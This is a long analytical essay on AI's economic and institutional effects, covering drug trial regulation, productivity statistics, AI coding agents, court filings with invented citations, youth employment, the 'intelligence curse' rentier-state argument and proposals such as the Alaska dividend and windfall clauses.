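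Epstein and Niazi contrast biosimilars with drugs that act on new targets. A biosimilar is a near copy of a complex medicine that doctors already use. Laboratories can often compare the two so precisely that another trial of whether the copy works adds little. But if a company designs an Alzheimer's drug that is the first to act on its target, nobody knows whether acting on that target helps patients, and a computer model can't settle the question, however confident people are in it. Many drugs fall between these cases, so regulators would still have to judge how much uncertainty remains.

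Australia's system for early trials looks like a safe way to save time. An ethics committee with scientific expertise approves most of them, and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo reports that trial sites there can begin dosing about twice as fast as in the United States, although her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA has 30 days to object to a first human trial, so much of any further saving would have to come from preparing less paperwork.

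Notification would therefore save months, not years, for each drug. It could matter more if it let researchers run many more early trials and so learn sooner which biological ideas were wrong. The risk is limited because a phase 1 trial exposes only 20 to 100 people, but a weak ethics committee could still miss a danger to them. Teslo would require American committees to have more expertise and would let the FDA intervene in risky cases such as new gene therapies.

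Simulated evidence could save more time, but how much depends on what it replaces. Suppose a trial like rentosertib's needs 320 patients, half of them on a placebo, and recruits 20 a month. Recruitment takes 16 months, and the last patient's follow-up takes another 12. A synthetic control arm that replaced every placebo patient would halve recruitment, cutting the total from 28 months to 20.

That saving is worthwhile if the patients in the old data would have fared like the ones in the trial. In rentosertib's earlier trial, the difference between 60 mg once a day and placebo was about 119 milliliters. If the researchers had replaced the placebo group with records of past patients who lost 50 milliliters over the same period, the difference would have appeared to be 148 milliliters, or 25 percent larger. An error like this matters little for a drug that works extremely well, but it could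 get a useless drug approved.

A model's predictions of dose and toxicity are easier to check than a replacement for the placebo group, because people will still take the drug in a trial afterward. Epstein and Niazi want companies to test such models against real patients' outcomes and let reviewers see their training data, assumptions and known failures. Checking one model against another wouldn't be enough, since both may have been trained on the same misleading animal studies.

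Surrogate endpoints could save years, and they also carry the greatest risk. Osteoporosis trials, for example, could be far smaller if they measured bone density instead of fractures. But in a trial that Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35 percent without significantly reducing spinal fractures. It also made their bones more fragile, and they had about three times as many fractures outside the spine as the women on a placebo.

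A surrogate measurement works well when many trials show that changing it also changes the outcome. Regulators approved HIV drugs in the 1990s because the drugs reduced the amount of virus in the blood, and patients did live longer. The evidence for the surrogate used in Alzheimer's was much weaker. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although its two main trials hadn't clearly shown that it slowed the disease. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

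AI could help researchers find better surrogates by combining data from many past trials, but researchers have to get the data first. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as an endpoint. The main obstacles were that different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every competitor, and the approval process was long and unclear. Governments could start addressing all three problems before any surge in AI-designed drugs.

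When regulators approve a drug on a surrogate, they can require another trial to confirm that patients benefit. But once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Since the end of 2022, American law has therefore allowed the FDA to require that this trial be under way before it grants early approval.

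## AI productivity gains in firms, public offices and the labour market

Most firms don't need a regulator's approval to use AI, but they have to reorganize their work around it. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. In 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Electric motors supplied about 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, according to Devine (1983).

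A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Once owners gave each machine its own motor, they could build lighter, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

Owners had good reasons to wait, since the old factories still worked and power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for some thirty years, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. David and Wright attribute this surge partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labor market. Mass immigration had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices,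 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so managers had more reason to use each hour of work well.

A firm can start using AI without a new building, which removes one of the main reasons for the long wait. But its software, contracts and job descriptions still suit the old way of working.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a firm with 100 workers, each making one unit a day, moves 10 of them to redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured output per worker drops by 10 percent, although the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign is done, all 100 return to production and make 115 units a day, and productivity seems to rise by 28 percent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), because its graph dips and then climbs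 like a J.

The statistics go wrong twice, since they miss the redesign both when the firm produces it and when the firm benefits from it. Roughly, the error in measured productivity growth is

(share of output from unmeasured capital × growth of that capital) − (unmeasured investment as a share of output × growth of that investment).

If unmeasured investment equals 2 percent of output and doubles in a year, the statistics miss 2 points of growth. If capital from earlier redesigns accounts for 3 percent of output and grows by 20 percent, it adds 0.6 points that the statistics wrongly count as productivity growth. On balance, they understate productivity growth by 1.4 points. If investment has leveled off years later, but the capital it created accounts for 8 percent of output and still grows by 10 percent, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.8 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues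 calculated that counting the hidden investment around computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level.

The J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing result, because a technology that never raises productivity looks the same during the initial dip. Supporting the argument therefore requires separate evidence that firms are reorganizing.

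### What the official figures show

American productivity is currently rising. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6 percent, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year, and the actual rise during the quarter was about 1.2 percent. Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the whole year, which is a better guide because quarterly figures fluctuate.

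Recent US productivity growth is healthy but not extraordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at an average of 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is also 2.1 percent.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but one volatile quarter is weak evidence against their conclusion. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In a survey of executives in four countries, more than 80 percent reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over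 the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

The gains are easier to see in the industries that adopted AI first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the information sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than productivity in the economy overall. But if an industry makes up 5 percent of output and its productivity growth rises by 10 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only half a percentage point.

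### Code and the people who review it

AI should help soonest in software, because programmers can test much of its work immediately. Infobae reported that Anthropic, in a securities filing, said its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Decrypt reported in October that AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

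The two companies measured different things. An engineer who tells an AI system what to build, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second has steered the change without writing any of the code. And because AI often writes at length, 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress at that point. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

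OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents help more with some tasks than others. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents managed 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

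The time saved by an agent that succeeds at 46 percent of its tasks depends on how long its work takes to check. Without the agent, 100 three-hour tasks would take a person 300 hours. If someone spends half an hour checking each of the agent's attempts and then does the 54 failed tasks by hand, the total is 212 hours. If each check takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is 12 more than without the agent.

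Several studies suggest that review becomes a bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for managing engineering teams, examined data on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, but their reviews took 91 percent longer. Those teams may have differed in other ways, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors produced more code, so the most experienced ones reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own.

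AI tools have changed faster than researchers have been able to measure their effects. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the developers probably did work faster with AI, but many held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which made the comparison unreliable.

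AI can also review code, and good automatic tests let people skip much of the reading. The work left for people is deciding what to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't match the growth in code and experiments. AI companies are also close to a best case for productivity gains from AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, which few other firms could afford.

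### Emergency fixes for PHP

AI can also find faults in software faster than people can repair them. In 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on October 21. News had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites had installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

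A software fix protects only the sites that install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose a tenth of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix each day. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, about 4 percent of sites are still exposed by then. If AI lets them build it in 2 days, 81 percent of sites are still exposed.

The maintainers also can't safely store such findings until they have more time. A shelved drug candidate harms nobody, but anyone else with a similar AI system could discover an unrepaired flaw. In this case the system coped. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

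Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to read every report of a security flaw. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for such reports after a flood of AI-written ones, most of them wrong. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Yet Stenberg was delighted with one researcher's AI-assisted list of possible flaws, which led to dozens of repairs.

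Even accurate bug reports can be unwelcome. In late 2025, volunteers who maintain the video program FFmpeg complained that Google had used AI to find an obscure bug in code for playing a 1990s video game, and then left them to fix it. Companies that search for flaws with AI could supply tested fixes or pay the maintainers. Website owners would still have to install the updates, and a hospital or bank may need days to check that an update doesn't break anything.

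### Courts, tribunals and planning offices

Public offices have the same problem as journal editors and software maintainers, because AI lets people write documents quickly but reading them still takes time. A court can't ignore a 60-page complaint just because software wrote it in a minute. Counts of AI-assisted filings are mostly indirect, since people often don't disclose their use of AI.

The best-known count covers only failures. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually a nonexistent precedent. It held about 500 cases by November 2025. Charlotin said he had gone from finding about two a week before spring 2025 to two or three a day. Part of that rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers getting better at spotting invented material.

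In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The judges warned that lawyers who submit invented cases risk prosecution for contempt of court. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

Fines may make lawyers more careful, but they do little to help courts that receive too many accurate filings. Invented cases are also the easiest fault to catch, because a clerk or a simple program can look up each citation. A judge needs much longer to find the mistakes in a long argument that cites real cases but misunderstands them.

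Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes about dismissals and pay, received about 44,000 applications in the year to June 2025, roughly a tenth more than the year before. Its president, Adam Hatcher, has blamed AI tools for part of the growing workload. In one case, a man used ChatGPT to prepare a claim over a dismissal that had happened more than two years earlier, far past the deadline, and the Commission called the case hopeless. But applications also rise when employers dismiss more people, and some applicants may have good claims that they couldn't previously have put into words, in which case AI has improved their access to justice.

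In November 2025, *The Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to scan a planning application for grounds to object and draft the letter. Residents have a right to object, and some will raise problems that planners missed. But planning officers have to consider each valid point, so a hundred well-drafted letters can delay new homes even if they all make the same three points.

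Offices could charge higher fees to deter careless applicants, but the fees would also keep out poor people with good cases. Some offices have started to use AI themselves. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations by theme, and first used it on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. In October 2025, the American patent office began a trial in which software searches for earlier inventions and sends the applicant up to ten results. Applicants who see that their idea is old can then withdraw before an examiner starts work.

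Sorting documents is safer to automate than making decisions about them. If software sorts 100 letters into three groups by objection, an officer can check the result by reading a few from each. If the software also decides which objections matter, a resident whose unusual complaint was lost may never find out.

### Young workers

If AI lets firms do more with fewer people, the effect should appear in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in August 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had found a 13 percent gap in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. That earlier study compared workers within the same firms so that companies shrinking for other reasons wouldn't distort the result.

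A gap of 19 percent would appear if employment fell from 100 to 95 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 117 in others, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of exposed jobs disappeared. The gap began to open in late 2022, when AI systems were much weaker, interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, but not the effect of a firm's decision to cut programmers and keep sales staff.

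The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French firms' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. These findings are consistent because a large cut in hiring of young people can reduce headcount only slightly at first. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 leave each year, and firms hire 100 replacements, 30 of them young. If firms halve their hiring of young people, headcount falls by only 1.5 percent in the first year, so young applicants notice the change long before it is visible in total headcount.

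Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak job market for young people in general. This is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline, but it is compatible with the American and French findings, because those researchers ask whether exposed jobs did worse than others. The size of AI's effect may also differ between countries.

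In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios. They attributed the gap mainly to firms not hiring people rather than laying them off, and suggested AI as a possible cause. But this estimate is very sensitive to the assumed trend. For a workforce of 50 million, assuming annual growth of 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent adds about 1.6 million expected jobs after six years. They also reported that actual white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment grew by 4.4 million. The white-collar decline doesn't depend on an assumed trend, but it doesn't identify a cause either.

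Carollo and colleagues reviewed such studies and judge the effects on jobs small and mixed so far, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. People who kept their jobs haven't clearly shared in the productivity gains. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour rose by 2.2 percent while inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent. Workers' share of output was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. That share had been falling long before generative AI, so AI explains at most a small part of the decline.

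### What unemployment insurance and retraining could handle

American unemployment insurance could easily cover job losses at the present pace. The 700,000 jobs lost since April 2023 average about 16,000 a month, while around 200,000 people file new claims in an ordinary week. Even a much larger shock might be affordable. If 8 million people lost their jobs in a year and each drew $450 a week for 26 weeks, the maximum in most states, the cost would be about $94 billion, or 0.3 percent of national output.

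Paying that many people correctly would be harder. In the spring of 2020, more than 6 million Americans filed claims in a single week, and many waited months for their money. Congress's auditors later estimated fraud in the pandemic programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. States could modernize their computer systems before another surge.

Unemployment insurance also poorly fits the harm researchers have found so far. It pays people who have lost a job, so a graduate who hasn't found a first job usually gets nothing. Half a year of payments can support a worker through a recession, but not through the permanent decline of an occupation.

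Retraining could help with that, and some programs work well. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of American courses that prepare people for well-paid jobs in particular industries. Participants earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after they finished. But these courses are hard to expand quickly because they screen applicants and work closely with employers. A government that suddenly wanted ten times as many places would also need more experienced trainers, and it takes experienced trainers to train new ones.

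Courses can also help some people at others' expense. Crépon and colleagues (2013) ran a trial of job-search help in 235 French areas and varied the share of young job seekers who received it. Those who got help found stable work sooner, partly by taking jobs that others in the area would have got. If AI reduces the number of openings for beginners, training more beginners mostly changes who gets the jobs. Learning a new occupation also takes a year or two, and AI may have changed it by then.

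Governments can instead pay firms to take on beginners. France did so after 2020, and new apprenticeships more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. Many of the new apprentices were university students whom firms might have hired anyway, and later governments cut the subsidy because of its cost. Even so, France's experience shows that firms can create places for beginners within a few years, faster than a country can train many new instructors.

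## Whether income from AI would weaken governments as oil income has

Governments pay for unemployment insurance and retraining largely by taxing what people earn and spend. A government with plenty of oil money depends on its citizens much less. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives large rents from foreigners. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he observed that such a government can grow without taxing its people. It can then ignore most of them, bribe pressure groups and suppress dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

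Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways this might happen. People who pay little tax may care less about how the government spends its money. A government with oil money can also pay for more patronage, or for more soldiers and police. And because an oil field needs few workers, a country can get rich without the social changes that usually accompany growth and tend to produce democracy. Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make them less democratic. But he also quotes a skeptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, but saw little sign that taxes there had ever led to demands for accountability or democracy.

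### Oil money and taxes

Studies disagree about whether resource money replaces other taxes. Crivelli and Gupta (2014), in *Resource Blessing, Revenue Curse?*, examined 35 resource-rich countries and found that each extra percentage point of GDP in resource revenue reduced other revenue by about 0.3 points. At that rate, a government that gained oil revenue worth 10 percent of GDP would collect 3 points less from other sources and still have 7 points more to spend. *Investigating the fiscal resource curse* instead found that an extra point of resource revenue raised other taxes by about 0.3 points, perhaps because China also built infrastructure that helped other industries grow. It used the rise in commodity prices after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, a rise that exporting countries did little to cause.

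Even where taxes do fall, the government may not be escaping scrutiny. James (2015), in *US State Fiscal Policy and Natural Resources*, found that an extra dollar of resource revenue led American states to collect 25 cents less from other sources, spend 43 cents more and save 32 cents. A government acting in its residents' interests would do much the same. Tax revenue can also fall because of how a tax is designed. Arezki, Van der Ploeg and colleagues (2025), in *The VAT Paradox in Resource Dependent Economies*, found that introducing value added tax, which raises revenue in most countries, on average lowered it in countries that depend heavily on resource exports. Exporters can claim refunds of this tax, so it is poorly suited to a country that exports most of what it produces, whatever its politicians want.

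The link between taxes and scrutiny has some direct support. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a field experiment by Laura Paler in Blora, a district of Indonesia. People monitored officials more after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall revenue. In surveys in fifteen African countries, people demanded less democracy where resource rents had risen and tax enforcement seemed weaker. This is reasonable evidence about how individuals respond, but it doesn't show that governments stop answering to their citizens.

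### Oil and democracy

Most studies find that oil helps autocratic governments survive. A review cited by Ross pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and concluded that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with oil differ from others in lasting ways that researchers can't observe, so they followed each country over time, using data back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic.

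Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before 1980. After that, autocracies with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the rents from oil. A few foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries and began collecting the rents.

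Smith and Waldner think the remaining effect comes mostly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner even suggest that oil helped new democracies last in some regions. Studies conflict on countries that were already democratic when the money came, partly because so few democracies have a lot of oil. The evidence that oil money helps an autocrat who controls it is fairly good, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

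### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could give every government the incentives of a rentier state. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work. Firms stop hiring juniors, then replace more senior staff, because rivals that do so would otherwise beat them.
2. Human labor therefore loses most of its value. Wages could even fall below what a person needs to live on.
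3. The income from AI goes to a few companies, to the owners of scarce things such as land, chips and electricity, and to the governments that tax them.
4. States and firms invest in people because people bring them taxes and profits, or can threaten their hold on power.

If all four hold, powerful organizations lose their reason to pay for schools, health care or a welfare state. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government gains little by funding a school whose pupils will never earn enough to tax. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries and knows that its oil will run out one day. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and add that AI could reduce the state's need for people in its security forces and courts.

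The premise about wages is far from certain. Drago and Laine cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In another version, some tasks can't be automated, and wages fall sharply but later recover. So the argument, like Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts, depends on whether some work will always need people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, presents the intelligence curse alongside the more optimistic view that AI will automate parts of jobs and create new ones, as earlier machines did. The small and mixed employment effects measured so far can't settle this, because today's AI doesn't meet the first premise.

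The premise about incentives leaves out much of what governments do now. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and care for retired people, most of whom will never work again, because retired people vote and many voters think the spending is right. Drago and Laine count votes as a source of power, so their argument holds only if elections stop constraining governments once labor loses its value. They say much less about how that would happen in an established democracy than about why firms would replace workers.

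Not all autocracies neglect people they don't need, either. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine reply that a government with advanced AI could detect nearly every such threat. That may be true of a dictatorship, but it is a claim about surveillance and weapons, so it can't be tested against the history of oil.

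Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the curse to take hold as other countries come to resemble these two. But Norway still funds excellent public services, and Ireland has kept investing in its people during its corporation tax windfall. Revenue shares can show that a government depends less on taxing workers, but not that it has begun to neglect them.

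### Where AI differs from oil

Competition could keep AI companies from capturing much of the income from AI. Suppose an AI system does work worth $100 at a cost of $10. A company without rivals might charge $90 and keep $80 as rent. If another company copies the methods and the price falls to $12, the rent falls to $2 and customers gain $88. Rivals can't undercut an oil producer this way because they can't copy its oil field.

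It is hard to predict how far competition will go. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a model of Britain, puts AI rent at about an eighth of output if AI companies' share of the gains stays constant, about a quarter if their pricing power grows with automation, and nearly half if they also take over business from ordinary firms. The result depends mostly on assumptions about market power. As a rough comparison, fuel exports in 1995 equaled 13 percent of GDP in Norway, close to the model's lowest figure, and 34 percent in Saudi Arabia, well below its highest.

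Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, agrees that concentration depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the leading companies. But he argues that even in a competitive market, elites could lose interest in public education because they would no longer need educated workers. Cheap AI would do little to help people without an income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

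Most countries won't host a leading AI company, and they face nearly the opposite problem to a rentier state. Their governments would still need to tax their citizens, but those citizens could have less income to tax. If local firms replace workers with AI services from America or China, the government loses taxes on wages while much of the profit goes abroad. In the British model, a robot tax, a digital services tax and more domestic computing capacity work best in combination. In the scenario that raised the most revenue, they brought in about 5.2 percent of output, roughly a third of what Britain now collects from income tax and national insurance.

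AI companies can also move some of their business abroad, whereas an oil well can't move. Data centers can't move once built, which gives people nearby some leverage. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) cites a March survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. It argues that citizens keep some power over the AI industry as long as it needs their land, water, electricity and permission. But a company can often build elsewhere, so one town's refusal protects that town more than it protects workers in general.

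Established democracies look safer than countries that found oil under weak institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. *The "Resource Curse"* (Clase, 2026) describes a recent Princeton model in which regions that start with more education and stronger communities are much more likely to avoid the curse. In the same model, a temporary shock can push even a diversified economy into dependence that is hard to reverse. A commenter on the online edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The criticism is fair, and it weakens both the reassurance drawn from Norway and the warning drawn from Congo.

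If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters whether the state receives the money. Income from AI now goes mostly to private companies. Oil rents did too before the 1970s, and in that period oil did little to protect autocrats. A government that took over the AI industry could become independent of its citizens, which is the concern behind the rentier argument. But leaving the money with a few companies gives them political power. Several proposals for sharing AI income are therefore meant to get it to citizens without leaving governments or companies in control of it.

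### The Alaska dividend

Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982. After the discovery of its huge Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, a single sale of drilling rights the next year raised $900 million, more than the state's whole budget. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, reports that the government spent so freely that within a few years it had the highest spending per person of any state. In 1976, voters amended the constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar payments go into the fund's principal, and the legislature can spend only the earnings.

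Every October, Alaska pays each resident, including children, the same amount from its Permanent Fund. It paid $1,312 in 2023 and about $1,000 in 2025, the lowest payment ever when adjusted for inflation. The money has kept 15,000 to 25,000 people, or 2 to 3 percent of the population, above the poverty line. The fund has grown from $734,000 in 1977 to more than $80 billion.

The dividend doesn't seem to have made Alaskans stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while spending from the dividend created jobs for others. Because the payment is only $1,000 or $2,000, we can't infer from these results what people would do if they received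 enough to live on.

Politicians have been tempted to spend from the fund whenever oil revenue has fallen. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to use some of its earnings for public services. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature could set the amount regardless of the formula in the law. Since 2018, about 5 percent of the fund's average value has gone into the state budget each year, and the legislature decides how to divide it. Five percent of $80 billion is $4 billion, or more than $5,000 per resident, so the 2025 dividend left the government with about four fifths of the money.

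The dividend can also create pressure to cut public services. Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 after promising bigger dividends, and the next year he vetoed $444 million of state spending, including $130 million for the university. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, so residents received a check from the state and paid it little. Kaznacheev argues that the dividend makes people watch how the government manages its oil wealth. It has certainly made them defend the dividend, but they can do that and still let the university decline, which is close to the neglect that Drago and Laine fear.

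Kaznacheev thinks AI income doesn't fit the Alaskan model because companies create it through investment and innovation, while the public has a claim to minerals in the ground. He concludes that AI income isn't economic rent. But a company that can charge far more than its costs because it has no rivals earns rent, even if it built the product itself. He is right, though, that Alaska owned its oil before anyone drilled for it, while a government has to tax or buy its share of an AI company.

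A fund that supported people fully would also have to be very large. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, as Alaska's does, it would need to hold $82 trillion, or about two and a half years of the country's output.

### Proposals for sharing income from AI

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that makes $3 trillion in profit in a year owes about $371 billion, or $45 for each person on Earth.

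A company can easily make the promise while such profits seem unlikely, but by the time it owes large sums, it is also powerful enough to break the promise. OpenAI similarly once limited its investors' returns and assigned anything above the limit to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the limit and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. Those shares are valuable, but this shows that a company can renegotiate such a commitment before the windfall arrives.

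Public wealth funds would give citizens a share of the gains from AI by law. According to Kaznacheev, a 2026 OpenAI policy paper proposed funds that would pool these gains and distribute them to the public. OpenAI would have to contribute, so the size of its contribution matters more than the principle. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes that AI companies pay a tax into a public fund in newly issued shares. A company with a billion shares might give the fund 30 million new ones, giving the public 2.9 percent of the company. This works even if the company has no profits yet. But a government that owns AI shares earns more when AI companies face less competition, so it has a reason to protect them from rivals and from strict rules.

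Anthropic's economic framework, which accompanied Amodei's June essay on policy, recommends different measures at different levels of American unemployment. At about 5 percent unemployment, it recommends opening existing government-backed investment accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. These accounts start with $1,000 from the government for each child born between 2025 and 2028, which would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 at an annual return of 7 percent. Even if AI shares did three times as well, the account would replace only a few months of wages, and a single company's shares could lose most of their value.

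At 10 percent unemployment, the framework puts expanded unemployment insurance first. If unemployment rises to levels never seen before, it suggests new taxes, basic income, public wealth funds and ways of sharing company ownership, but Anthropic says it is less certain about these measures and names no tax rates. Unemployment is an imperfect trigger because people could keep their jobs while their pay falls, so the framework also recommends watching wages and labor's share of national income.

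A government would need revenue to pay for a basic income, and the American federal government now gets about four fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have studied what could replace these taxes. While people still do most of the spending, a government can tax consumption, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or benefits. If AI systems eventually earn most of the income and reinvest it in more machines, a consumption tax would raise little, and the government would have to tax the capital. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4 percent of the capital's value a year. If $100 of AI capital earns $10 in a year, the government takes $4 for people to spend and the other $6 is reinvested. The owners would have a strong reason to move to a country with a lower rate, so the tax would probably need international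 agreement.

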